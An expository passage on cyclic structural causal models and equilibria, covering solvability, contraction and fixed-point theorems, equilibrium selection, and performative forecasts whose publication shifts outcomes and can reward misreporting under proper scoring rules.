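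Now suppose a court freezes the surcharge at its usual level, which is the intervention do(x₃ = 0). With the same noise, the remaining equations are x₁ = x₂ + 1 and x₂ = x₁ + 1. These have no solution, because the sellers can't each charge 1 more than the other. For any frozen value of x₃, the two equations have a solution only if x₃ + e₁ + e₂ = 0, which has probability zero when the noise is continuous.

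We can detect the problem in advance from the principal minors. The minor for x₁ and x₂ is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, while all the others are 1 or −1. Another sign is that the formula for x₃ doesn't include the regulator's own noise, e₃. In this model, the surcharge takes whatever value makes the two sellers' rules compatible, and the regulator's equation only determines how high the prices are. Once the court removes the regulator's reaction, nothing keeps the sellers' rules compatible.

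The result is the same whether the regulator reinforces price changes or resists them. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2018) gives a nearly identical model in which the third variable moves in the opposite direction to the first. Fixing the third variable at 1 again leaves the model with no solution, and fixing the second at 1 as well restores a solution.

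A nonlinear model with exactly one solution can end up with none, or more than one, when a variable is fixed. The *Supplement to "Foundations of Structural Causal Models"* gives an example whose only solution is (0, 1). Fixing the first variable at any value other than 0 leaves no solution, and fixing the second at any value above 1 leaves two possible values for the first.

If the court froze the surcharge, the sellers would still charge something. They might raise their prices week after week, or one might give up matching. Because the equations have no solution in that case, the two matching rules can't both describe settled behaviour under a frozen surcharge, and the modeller needs a different model. The original model may still work for other interventions. Fixing either seller's price leaves equations with exactly one solution, so someone who only wants to study a price cap on one seller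 doesn't need the model to be simple.

### Nonlinear equations

When there is no determinant to compute, the most useful test is whether the agents' combined response is a contraction. A function g is a contraction if there is a constant L below 1 such that the distance between g(x) and g(y) is at most L times the distance between x and y, for all x and y. Banach's fixed-point theorem states that a contraction from a complete space (one without gaps, such as the line or the plane) to itself has exactly one fixed point. It can't have two, because g would leave both where they are instead of bringing them closer together. To see that it has one, suppose we apply g repeatedly from any starting point. Each step is at most L times as long as the one before, so the points converge to a limit, and that limit is a fixed point.

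Suppose the two firms can't make negative amounts, so a = max(0, 12 − ½b) and likewise for b. These equations are no longer linear, but changing a forecast by 1 still changes the output by at most ½. The combined response is a contraction with L = ½, so (8, 8) is the only solution.

If the equations are a contraction over all real values, measured in ordinary straight-line distance, they still have exactly one solution after any intervention. Suppose two points differ only in the variables the experimenter left free. The full response shrinks the distance between them by at least a factor of L, and ignoring the fixed variables can't move the results further apart. The remaining equations are therefore also a contraction, so the model is simple.

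Even if the whole system converges when the agents repeatedly adjust, it may not have a unique solution once some variables are held fixed. Suppose the regulator lowers the surcharge by 1 whenever seller 1's price rises by 1, so that x₃ = −x₁ + e₃, and the other two equations are unchanged. If all three parties update at once, they reach the unique solution after three rounds from any starting point. But if the surcharge is held fixed, each seller still tries to match the other's price plus a markup, so their two equations don't have exactly one solution. The joint update of all three is not a contraction in straight-line distance, because a change of 1 in x₁ changes both x₂ and x₃ by 1.

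Brouwer's theorem needs weaker assumptions but guarantees only that a solution exists, not that it is unique. It states that a continuous function from a compact convex set to itself has at least one fixed point. For lists of numbers, compact means bounded and including its boundary, and convex means that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it. Suppose the top-up firms, with their incompatible targets of 15 and 12, can each make between 0 and 12 units. The possible pairs of outputs form a square and the responses are continuous, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution. The solution is (12, 0), where A runs at full capacity and still falls short of 15, while B makes nothing because A's output already meets B's target. If both firms aim for 12, the theorem still applies, but every split of the 12 units is a solution. Continuity alone would not guarantee a solution,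 since x₁ = x₂ + 1 and x₂ = x₁ are also continuous but have no solution when x₁ and x₂ are unbounded.

### Yes-or-no choices

Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to agents who choose 0 or 1, because there is nothing between the two options. But there are few enough combinations to try them all. If each of two agents copies the other, the solutions are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If each does the opposite of the other, the solutions are (0, 1) and (1, 0). If one copies and the other does the opposite, none of the four pairs is a solution. The perverse agent in Transparent Newcomb was an example of the last case, because an accurate predictor copies the agent and the agent does the opposite of what was predicted.

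These are the only ways two such agents can respond to each other, so the number of solutions is always zero or two. A deterministic model of two yes-or-no agents has exactly one solution only if at least one of them ignores the other. If the model includes noise, at least one agent must ignore the other for almost every value of the noise. Mutual prediction is therefore incompatible with unique solvability for yes-or-no choices.

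Letting the agents randomize can restore a solution. Each agent then chooses a probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities form a convex set. An agent who always picks the better option still jumps from one choice to the other when its forecast crosses ½, so its response isn't continuous. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) applies Brouwer's theorem to logit responses, which are smooth. A logit agent picks better options more often, but never with certainty.

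Suppose a copier earns 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, and forecasts that the other agent will choose 1 with probability q. Its logit response is to choose 1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2q − 1)))

where λ measures how strongly the agent reacts to differences in payoff. The slope of this response is never more than λ/2, so two copiers form a contraction if λ is below 2. When λ = 1, their only solution is for both to choose 1 with probability ½. When λ = 4, there are three solutions, in which both choose 1 with probability 0.5, about 0.98 or about 0.02. So Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution at every λ, but the solution is unique only when the agents react weakly. A copier facing an agent who does the opposite has just one solution, ½ for both, however large λ is.

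### What recent papers assume

Methods that learn cyclic models from data often assume solvability. *SCOUT* (Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri, 2026) learns nonlinear cyclic graphs from experiments whose targets are unknown. It assumes that the equations have exactly one solution for each draw of the noise, including under each intervention in the data. To enforce this, it represents the causal mechanisms with neural networks and rescales their weights throughout training to keep the functions contractive. Contraction also makes the likelihood easier to compute, because it guarantees that the infinite series used for a determinant converges.

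Some of the interventions in the paper always leave the equations solvable. Shifting the average of a noise variable is one example, because the original equations have a solution for every value of the noise. Interventions that change a mechanism can make the equations unsolvable, and the paper allows these only if the changed equations still have a solution.

This restriction may be reasonable for the gene networks that partly motivate the method, but it excludes many cases with strategic agents. Two sellers who match each other's prices are excluded, and so are the two firms that each want to adopt the same technical standard, because a contraction can't have two equilibria. Even the ordinary output market is excluded once a third firm enters. If each of three firms forecasts 1 more unit from each of its two rivals, each cuts its own output by 1, so the change doesn't shrink. With four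 firms, each cuts its output by 1.5, and the change grows. Yet these markets have exactly one solution, by the determinants above, before and after any intervention that fixes some firms' outputs. A method that can only fit contractive functions would still fit one to such a market, so the fit would be no evidence that the firms respond weakly to each other.

Dadgostari and Nazemi, who combine games with cyclic SCMs, also begin with contraction but point out that the determinant condition is weaker. In their grid model, repeated adjustment diverges whenever a parameter c is above ½, while the determinant, 1 + 2c, is far from zero. For nonlinear games they use a similar condition, that the matrix of derivatives at a solution is invertible. This rules out other solutions nearby, but there may be others further away, in which case the modeller has to say which one occurs.

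They also require less than a simple SCM does. In their framework, an intervention is well defined whenever the changed equations are uniquely solvable with respect to each strongly connected component. A strongly connected component is a maximal set of variables in which every variable can be reached from every other along arrows. The modeller can therefore check one intervention at a time, and may change payoffs or the set of players as well as fix actions. Adding a third firm to the market passes this test, although the contraction property no longer holds. Each firm's output then falls from 8 to 6.

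## Saying what the equilibrium stands for and which one occurs

The original equations for the two firms have exactly one solution, (8, 8), but the 8 could be the level at which weekly adjustment stops, the average of outputs that never stop moving, or the plan that two managers reach by reasoning about each other. Each interpretation needs its own justification, and the same responses can lead to different predictions under different interpretations. If the equations have several solutions, the modeller also needs a reason to expect a particular one.

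### A resting state

Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, start from differential equations, which give the rate at which each variable changes. Suppose each firm changes its output in proportion to the gap between its best response and what it makes now:

rate of change of a = r × (12 − ½b − a)

rate of change of b = s × (12 − ½a − b)

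At rest both rates are zero, so both brackets are zero. This gives back a = 12 − ½b and b = 12 − ½a. The speeds r and s drop out, so different dynamics can lead to the same SCM, as Mooij and colleagues point out.

Setting the rates to zero also hides which equation belongs to which firm, so they label each equation with its variable. The labels matter for interventions. Under do(b = 10), the modeller replaces B's equation with b = 10, and A's equation gives a = 7. Replacing A's equation by mistake would leave B's equation, 10 = 12 − ½a, which gives a = 4. That is the output of A that would lead B to choose 10 freely, rather than A's response when B's output is fixed at 10.

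In this reading, an intervention permanently holds a variable at one value from the start, and the modeller asks where the other variables end up. Mooij and colleagues call a system stable if it has a single equilibrium and reaches it from every starting state. They require the system to also be stable under each intervention that the model is meant to cover. A row of weights joined by springs meets this requirement, because friction brings the free weights to rest wherever the others are clamped.

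Rabbits and wolves don't meet it. In the standard predator-prey model, their numbers circle a fixed point forever without approaching it. If a warden holds the number of wolves constant, the only solution for the rabbits is almost always zero. With enough wolves the rabbits do die out, but with too few they multiply without limit, and zero still solves the equation. (Mooij and colleagues treat zero as the stable outcome in both cases, which overlooks this growth.)

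Real systems also receive new shocks before they have settled. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, allows for this in models where each variable depends linearly on past values and a random shock. He maps such models to SCMs that describe their equilibrium, and he too has to assume stability.

### An average

In 1970 the econometrician Franklin Fisher developed another reading from Wold and Strotz's idea that simultaneous equations approximate a chain with short lags. Suppose each firm responds every day to its rival's output of the day before, but the only published figures are 30-day averages. A's average output is 12 minus half of B's average over a window that starts and ends one day earlier. The two windows share 29 days, so if B's output goes from 12 to 8 during the month, B's two averages differ by only 4/30, or about 0.13. A's equation is off by half of that.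 The faster the firms react relative to the averaging period, the better the simultaneous equations fit.

The averages can satisfy the equations even if the outputs never settle. Suppose A makes what B made the day before, and B makes 16 minus what A made the day before. The only solution is (8, 8). Starting from (10, 8), the firms make (8, 6), (6, 8), (8, 10) and (10, 8), and then repeat. They never both make 8 units on the same day, but each averages 8 over the cycle. The averages satisfy the equations because the responses are straight lines, so the average response equals the response to the average. With curved responses the two generally differ, so the monthly averages need not satisfy the daily equations.

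### A long-run distribution

Yes-or-no choices can't settle at an average, and solving their equations simultaneously often fails. In *Cyclic Causal Models with Discrete Variables*, Poole and Crowley (2013) instead describe such systems by a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. In equilibrium, the probability of each state stays constant while the variables keep changing.

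In Poole and Crowley's example, A does the opposite of B with probability 0.9, and B does the same as A with probability 0.9. If independent noise terms determine how each variable would respond to each value of the other, A is set to do the opposite of B, whatever B does, in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, and B is set to copy A, whatever A does, also in 81%. Both hold in about 66% of cases, and the equations then have no solution. They prove more generally that the noise terms in such a cycle can't be independent if all four response probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

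The Markov chain avoids the contradiction by alternating between updates to A and B, but the result depends on which variable it updates last. Suppose a third variable, C, is true with probability 0.9 if A and B match and 0.1 if they don't. If B is updated last, A and B match 90% of the time, and C is true with probability 0.82. If A is updated last, they match only 10% of the time, and C is true with probability 0.18. Both orders use the same causal probabilities, which an experimenter could have measured by setting each variable in turn. A and B are each true half the time in either order, so data on A alone or B alone would not distinguish the two orders.

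### A solution that nobody reaches

A Nash equilibrium has a different justification, namely that no agent would gain by changing its strategy alone. This is a reason to stay at the equilibrium once there, but it doesn't explain how the agents got there. To see why that matters, change the ½ in the firms' equations to 2:

a = 12 − 2b

b = 12 − 2a

The solution is a = b = 4. The determinant is 1 − 4 = −3, and each equation alone has one solution, so the model is simple. But if both firms make 5 and then respond to each other, they make 2, then 8, then −4, doubling their distance from the solution each round.

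The new machine raises A's constant from 12 to 15. The solution moves to a = 3 and b = 6, so A makes less because its position has improved. The algebra is correct, but the firms would not reach this solution by responding to each other. Starting from (4, 4), A responds to B's output of 4 by raising its own to 15 − 8 = 7. B's best response to 7 is 12 − 14 = −2, which in practice means shutting down, and A then expands to 15.

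Let s and t be the slopes of the two firms' responses. If st is above 1, the firms move away from the fixed point even when each moves gradually towards its best response, however slow either firm is. Raising A's constant by 1 changes a by 1/(1 − st), which is 4/3 in the original market and −1/3 here. This change is negative exactly when st is above 1. So in a two-firm model, the prediction that A's output falls applies only to an equilibrium that gradual adjustment would never reach.

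Divergence under full best responses is less serious when the slopes have opposite signs. If A raises its output by 2 for each unit B adds, and B cuts its output by 2 for each unit A adds, full responses overshoot by more each time. Small steps toward the best responses still converge, because the product of the slopes, st, is −4, which is below 1. The equations in Dadgostari and Nazemi's grid model also have a solution when repeated adjustment diverges, but whether an actual grid would settle there depends on how its parts adjust.

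If the firms can't make negative amounts, the steeper equations also have the solutions (12, 0) and (0, 12), where one firm has driven out the other. Small disturbances die out at both. When A's constant rises to 15, these solutions become (15, 0) and (0, 12). So the same change raises A's output, lowers it or leaves it unchanged, depending on which equilibrium the market is in. The prediction of 3 and 6 could still be right if, for example, a mediator announced those figures and both firms believed them, since neither would then gain by producing a different amount. The modeller would need evidence of such a mediator, or of something else with the same effect.

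### Going together or staying at home

Multiple equilibria are common when agents want to coordinate. Suppose two traders each decide whether to go to a market. A trader who goes gets 2 if the other also goes and −1 if not, and a trader who stays home gets 0. If a trader forecasts that the other will go with probability q, her expected payoff from going is 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1. Her best response is to go if q is above 1/3 and to stay home if it is below. At exactly 1/3 she is indifferent.

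Both traders go with the same probability at three fixed points: 0, 1/3 and 1. Stability rules out 1/3, because a forecast slightly above it makes both traders go and one slightly below it makes both stay. Stability doesn't determine which of 0 and 1 occurs.

As with the two copiers, logit responses give a single fixed point only when λ, which measures how strongly the agents react to payoffs, is low. A trader now goes with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(3q − 1))). When λ = 1, each trader goes with probability 0.80 at the only fixed point. Two more fixed points appear when λ reaches about 3.1. At λ = 4 the three are about 0.02, 0.23 and 0.9997, and they approach 0, 1/3 and 1 as λ grows. The middle one is again unstable.

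This calculation assumes that each trader responds to a correct forecast of the other's *probability* of going. Suppose instead that, with the same payoffs and λ = 4, each responds to what the other did last time. Each then goes with probability 0.9997 if the other went and 0.018 if the other stayed home. The resulting Markov chain has a single long-run distribution, in which each trader goes about 98% of the time. Both sometimes stay home for a while, but eventually one goes by chance and the other follows. The same response formula therefore yields three equilibria when traders respond to forecast probabilities, but only one when they respond to past actions.

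### What to do about several equilibria

In a July 2026 preprint, Dadgostari and Nazemi include the selection rule in their definition of an equilibrium causal game, alongside the players, their actions and their payoffs. The modeller can then change the rule, an intervention they write as do(Sel), to represent a change of convention that leaves everyone's options and payoffs unchanged. Sweden made roughly this kind of change in 1967, when its drivers moved from the left side of the road to the right.

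White and Chalak (2009), in *Settable Systems*, drop the requirement that a causal model have a unique fixed point. They give each variable two roles: a *setting*, which is a value someone imposes, and a *response*, which is the value the variable takes when it is free to react. The modeller also states which variables respond together while the others stay at imposed settings. If the traders respond one at a time, each has a well-defined response to any setting of the other, whether or not an equilibrium exists.

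The case for this approach is clearest in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails. One tries to match the other, who tries to avoid a match, so, as before, no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. Forcing the first player to show heads would still change what the second does. White and Chalak keep such claims and need an equilibrium only to describe what happens when both players respond together. If there are several equilibria, they choose one by a convention, such as taking the one with the higher payoff for both players. Under that convention, the traders go. The convention doesn't help a couple who want to spend the evening together when one prefers boxing and the other opera, because neither equilibrium is better for both.

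Randomised choices make the selection harder. At the fixed point of 1/3, a trader is indifferent, so every probability of going is a best response for her, but only 1/3 keeps the other trader indifferent. To write her best response as a function that leads to this equilibrium, the modeller must already know it and put 1/3 into the function. White and Chalak call this an "awkward reversal" because the response functions should determine the equilibrium.

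A modeller with no basis for a rule can report every solution, as Hammond and colleagues did for the worker and the employer. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, build this into the definition of a causal model. Their generalised structural equation model is a function that takes the outside conditions and an intervention and returns a set of outcomes. The outcomes need not come from solving equations, but any variable fixed by the intervention must have its fixed value in every outcome. Halpern and Peters (2021), in *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, report that every ordinary structural equation model has an equivalent model of this kind.

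Leaving randomised choices aside, the traders' set of possible outcomes without an intervention is {both go, both stay}. Forcing A to go leaves only "both go", and forcing A to stay leaves only "both stay". So we don't need to know what the traders would do if left alone to conclude that A's choice determines B's. But we can't work out how much difference forcing A to go would make on a typical day, because the set contains no probabilities.

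### Whether the rule survives the intervention

A selection rule that fits past behaviour may fail after a change. Suppose the two traders have always gone to the market. One rule is that they choose the equilibrium that pays more. Another is that each trader goes if going would be worthwhile when the other has an even chance of going. At q = ½, going is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so both rules fit the traders' past behaviour.

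Now suppose the payoff for going alone is −3 instead of −1. Both going and both staying are still equilibria, and both going still has the higher payoff, so under the first rule they continue to go. But if each gives the other an even chance of going, the expected payoff of going is now 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so under the second rule they stay at home. The old data give no reason to prefer either prediction.

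A third possibility is that the traders follow habit and repeat whatever they did last time if it is still an equilibrium. Suppose the town charges 3 for entry on one day. Going then loses money even if both go, so both stay at home. When the charge ends, the traders go back to the market if they choose the equilibrium that pays more, but they stay at home if they follow habit. With habit, a temporary intervention has a permanent effect, and the modeller can't predict behaviour from today's payoffs alone.

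White and Chalak's framework treats the selection rule as a fixed attribute of the system, so a modeller who believes that a policy will change the convention has to describe a different system. Dadgostari and Nazemi can represent that change, but they state their results only for games that are "selection-stable", and their theorem on which effects data can identify doesn't cover selection among several equilibria. Reporting the whole set of equilibria avoids the need for a selection rule but gives a weaker answer. Raising the cost of going alone, for example, leaves the set unchanged, so the modeller can't tell whether the traders will change what they do.

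It therefore makes sense to start from the whole set of equilibria and narrow it only with a rule that has held up under similar changes. The fact that the traders went every day for years doesn't show that a rule has held up under such changes, because the payoffs stayed the same throughout.

### Equilibria that an SCM cannot express

Sometimes the modeller knows which equilibrium occurs but can't put that knowledge into an SCM. Suppose the traders always go when no one intervenes, but each copies the other whenever someone forces the other's choice. To predict the forced cases correctly, A's equation must be a = b and B's must be b = a. These equations also allow both to stay at home, and changing either equation to rule that out would give a wrong answer in one of the forced cases. A generalised structural equation model can represent the traders because the modeller can list "both go"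 as the only outcome without an intervention.

Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, prove a result of the same form for a common chemical reaction. An enzyme binds to a substrate to form a complex, which then breaks up into a product and the free enzyme. Substrate flows in at a constant rate and product flows out. The total amount of enzyme, free and bound, never changes, and it affects where the reaction settles. At the reaction rates used in the paper's simulations, the equilibrium substrate level is 0.8 when this total is 1 and about 0.31 when it is 2.

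Their proof considers interventions that fix three of the four concentrations. Each intervention determines the equation for the remaining concentration, just as forcing one trader determined the other's equation. None of the four equations contains the starting amounts, so many equilibria satisfy all four, and the equations don't determine which one the starting amounts produce. Adding the starting amounts as exogenous variables doesn't help, because the remaining concentration doesn't depend on them under these interventions.

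Blom and colleagues propose *causal constraints models* to solve this. Each constraint comes with a statement of the interventions under which it holds. The equation for a concentration at equilibrium holds unless someone fixes that concentration. The constraint that free and bound enzyme add up to their initial total holds unless someone fixes either of them. In the same way, a modeller could add a constraint that both traders go, which holds unless someone forces a choice. However, these models don't yet have a graph that is as easy to read as an SCM's.

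### Holding a variable or letting it go

The enzyme example shows that some relations hold only while nobody intervenes on certain variables. Denver Dash argued that this makes many equilibrium models unfit for causal reasoning. Weinberger's *Intervening and Letting Go* defends them, using the example of a gas in a cylinder with a movable piston.

At equilibrium, pressure × volume is proportional to temperature. Suppose the weight on the piston keeps the pressure at 3 and the volume is 4, so the product is 12. Heating the gas until the product is 24 doubles the volume to 8 and leaves the pressure at 3. The equilibrium graph therefore has arrows from temperature and pressure to volume. But if a pin holds the piston in place before the heating, the volume stays at 4 and the pressure rises to 6. By the usual rule, do(volume = 4) deletes the arrows into volume and changes nothing else, so the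 graph wrongly implies that the pressure stays at 3.

According to Weinberger, Dash's objection rests on the *manipulation postulate*, which Dash stated with Marek Druzdzel. It says that intervening on a variable removes at most the arrows into that variable. Pinning the movable piston violates the postulate because it adds arrows from volume and temperature to pressure. Dash concluded that in such cases modellers should not rely on causal graphs learned from equilibrium data, and should use a dynamic model that includes the piston's motion.

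Weinberger replies that pulling the pin out is as much an action as pushing it in. The graph for the pinned piston can't predict the effect of pulling the pin out, and the graph for the free piston can't predict the effect of pushing it in. Only the free-piston graph's failure looks like a false prediction, because the do-operator represents holding a variable fixed and ordinary causal models have no operator for releasing one. Weinberger sees no reason to call one graph correct and the other defective. Each describes the gas under one arrangement, and the dynamic model shows how to derive both.

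Weinberger acknowledges a difficulty with this defence. Adding weight to the piston changes the pressure by first compressing the gas, so it isn't obvious that this counts as intervening on pressure. He answers that temperature changes how volume depends on pressure while the weight alone sets the equilibrium pressure, and that this is enough to establish that pressure causes volume in this arrangement. Even if he is right, Dash's worry matters in practice, because someone who has only the equilibrium graph can't tell from it that they should avoid intervening on volume.

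Regulating devices depend on this restriction. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, discusses the Watt governor, which lets more steam into an engine when it slows down and less when it speeds up. The governor matches the steam supply to the workload by responding to small changes in speed. If someone held the speed constant by outside force, the governor would stop responding to the workload.

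Agreements between firms can work in the same way. Suppose the two firms from the original market compete every week and each makes 6 units instead of 8, which earns them 72 each instead of 64. Each keeps to 6 because it expects the other to go back to 8 for good if it cheats. If a regulator then fixes A's output at 6, A can no longer retaliate, so B's best response is 12 − 3 = 9, which earns it 81. B's behaviour changes even though the regulator imposed the output A was already choosing.

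## Forecasts that change their own outcome, including an agent's forecast of itself

The problem is simpler than the two managers' when a trade journal forecasts each firm's output and the firms believe it, because only the journal makes a forecast. If the journal prints F, each firm makes 12 − ½F, so only a forecast of 8 comes true.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast F of an outcome Y *correct* if

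F = P(Y | do(F))

The right-hand side is the probability distribution of Y once someone has published F. A correct forecast is therefore a fixed point of the map from each forecast to the distribution it would produce.

The causal graph has a single arrow, F → Y, and no cycle. The firms produce something whatever the journal prints, so the model has a solution for every F. As with the two managers, the loop comes only from requiring F to be correct. If no forecast is correct, the forecaster can't succeed, but nothing is wrong with the causal model.

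A self-fulfilling forecast makes itself correct, and a self-defeating one makes itself incorrect. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The forecast is then correct, but it may have caused the death. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return, so the forecast is wrong but the patient benefits.

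Past forecasts are poor evidence about P(Y | do(F)), because forecasters tend to predict events that were likely anyway. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose assigning yes-or-no predictions at random and testing whether outcomes differ between the two groups, though a hospital could not ethically assign predictions of death this way. By their simplest formula, detecting a rise in an event's probability from 0.3 to 0.8 takes at least 8 cases per group, and detecting a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 takes about 770.

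### When a correct forecast exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts invalidate themselves because people act on them. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the 1954 replies by Herbert Simon, on election polls, and by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, on prices.

Suppose a poll forecasts that a candidate will get a share p of the vote, and R(p) is the share she gets once voters have read it. Voters may flock to the leader, so that R rises with p, or rally to the underdog, so that R falls. In either case R(p) is between 0 and 1, so R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If R has no jumps, the difference is zero for some p from 0 to 1, and a forecast of that share comes true. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

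The argument requires R to be continuous and the outcome to be bounded, and it doesn't identify which p to publish. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know R to find that p, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose each firm averages the journal's forecast, F, with its own guess that its rival will make 6. It then expects its rival to make 3 + ½F and makes 10.5 − ¼F itself, so the correct forecast is 8.4. An editor who thinks the firms fully believe the forecast prints 8, and each firm makes 8.5.

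Palacio-Vera finds that this knowledge matters less when enough people do the opposite of what they expect from others, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be busy. They revise their expectations after each mistake, and the group settles at one stable outcome that the forecaster can announce. When everyone wants to do what the others do, as in a bank run, the outcome depends on whether people believe the forecast.

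The existence result can fail under uncertainty, even in markets that otherwise behave well. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a general model of exchange and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

A jump in R is enough to rule out a correct forecast. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecaster publishes the probability F of a large Covid-19 outbreak, and the authorities impose social distancing if F is above ½. The outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. The correct probability is therefore 1 when F is at most ½ and 0 when F is above ½, so no forecast is correct. Publishing a probability instead of a yes or no doesn't help, because the authorities respond only to whether it exceeds ½. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative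 Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that such thresholds are common in medicine, where doctors treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level.

Smoothing out the jump restores a correct forecast, but not necessarily a useful one. Suppose the chance that the authorities act rises steadily from 0 at F = 0.49 to 1 at F = 0.51. A forecast of 0.5 is now correct. But if the forecaster publishes 0.51 by mistake, the authorities are certain to act, and the probability of an outbreak drops from 0.5 to 0.

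More than one forecast can also be correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run, which its readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the paper's formula, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct. The forecast the newspaper prints determines which equilibrium occurs, so the newspaper acts as the selection rule.

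### Paying for accuracy

If several forecasts are possible, what the forecaster wants matters. One might try to settle the choice by rewarding accuracy. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier loss, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the event has a fixed probability of 0.6, the expected loss is (p − 0.6)² + 0.24, which is smallest at p = 0.6. A scoring rule is *proper* if, as here, a forecaster can't do better on average than by reporting the true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse.

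Now suppose that publishing p changes the event's probability to

g(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

If a forecast of p gives the event probability g(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the only correct forecast is 0.6. The expected Brier loss is g(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − g(p))p², which simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p and so falls as p rises. A forecaster minimizing this loss therefore reports 1, although the event then has probability 0.8.

The loss is the squared error in the probability plus the loss that would remain even if the forecaster knew the probability exactly, because the event itself is uncertain.

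| Forecast p | Resulting probability g | Error, (p − g)² | Remaining uncertainty, g(1 − g) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The forecaster loses 0.04 in accuracy by reporting 1 instead of 0.6, but gains 0.08 by making the event easier to predict. Proper scoring rules normally work because the forecaster can't change how predictable the event is. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that proper rules can reward this kind of manipulation.

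Changing to another proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, some response function has a single correct forecast that scores worse than another report. This can happen even when the response function dampens changes in the forecast, as g does. They also show that for a response function drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, with probability one no correct forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is the best report.

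The size of the distortion depends on how much influence the forecaster has. For the Brier loss and a response with slope α, their bound limits the difference between the report and the resulting probability to α times the report's distance from ½. If the slope in the example falls to 0.2 and the correct forecast stays at 0.6, the best report is about 0.633 and the event's probability is about 0.607. The gap of about 0.027 equals the bound.

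In the bank example, the scoring rule rewards a forecast that is both inaccurate and harmful. The correct forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected loss, 0.09, so a newspaper that cared only about its score would be indifferent between a bank that probably survives and one that probably fails. It would minimize its expected loss by announcing that a run is certain. The run would then happen with probability 0.946, for an expected loss of 0.054.

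For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules that bring the forecaster's best report arbitrarily close to the resulting probability, provided they know a limit on the forecaster's influence. But these rules need very uneven stakes. The same small error may cost the forecaster millions near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best report will be this close.

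### Forecasting what follows from each response

The outbreak forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two forecasts, the probability of an outbreak with distancing and the probability without it. The correct values are 0 and 1, respectively. If the authorities choose the policy with the lower probability, they impose distancing and there is no outbreak. Both forecasts are still correct after everyone has read them.

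This works because the forecast F affects the outbreak only through the policy A. Boeken and colleagues call the target Y *forecast-invariant* if P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A), which means that once A is known, the forecast makes no further difference to Y. They show how to check this in an acyclic causal graph using *d-separation*, the standard graphical rule for independence. F and Y are d-separated given A if A blocks every path between them.

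This commonly fails in two ways. A frightening forecast may make people stay at home whatever the authorities decide, which adds a direct arrow from F to Y. Or the authorities may also look at hospital data that the forecaster hasn't seen. If they impose distancing despite a mild forecast, the hospital data are probably alarming, so the risk given their decision still depends on the forecast.

Their main theorem states that, for a given graph, F and Y are d-separated given A if and only if *every* model compatible with that graph has a correct forecast of Y given A. If some path remains open, they can build a self-defeating mechanism along it. Some models with an open path still have a correct forecast. For example, the response 0.3 + 0.5p has no policy to condition on, but 0.6 is a correct forecast. The graph F → Y can't guarantee one, though, because the outbreak with a threshold has the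 same graph and no correct forecast. They assume that A takes discrete values, such as "distancing" and "no distancing", and admit that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

The trade journal could use the same method by printing how much a firm would produce for each amount it might expect from its rival. This table stays correct no matter who reads it, because it only lists the firm's best responses. But it doesn't show how much the firms will produce. To find that, readers must still solve for the equilibrium output of 8.

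A forecaster whose pay depends on a score can earn more by misreporting a conditional forecast. Suppose a company asks an adviser how likely each of two marketing campaigns is to succeed, and will run the one with the higher figure. The true probabilities are 50% and 25%. If the adviser reports both honestly, the company runs the first campaign, and the adviser's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the adviser reports 20% for the first and 25% for the second, the company runs the second, and the expected loss is about 0.19. The adviser is not penalized for the false report on the first campaign because the company never runs it.

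Boeken and colleagues, who adapt this example from earlier work on decision markets, prove that even with forecast-invariant targets, no ordinary scoring rule that meets a mild condition always rewards a forecast that is correct for the actions that can occur. Their proof uses a decision maker who takes the more predictable action only if the forecaster reports one particular wrong figure for it. The forecaster then gains by reporting that figure, even after being penalized for the error. Ordinary scoring rules still can't guarantee that they reward correct forecasts when every action has some chance of being chosen.

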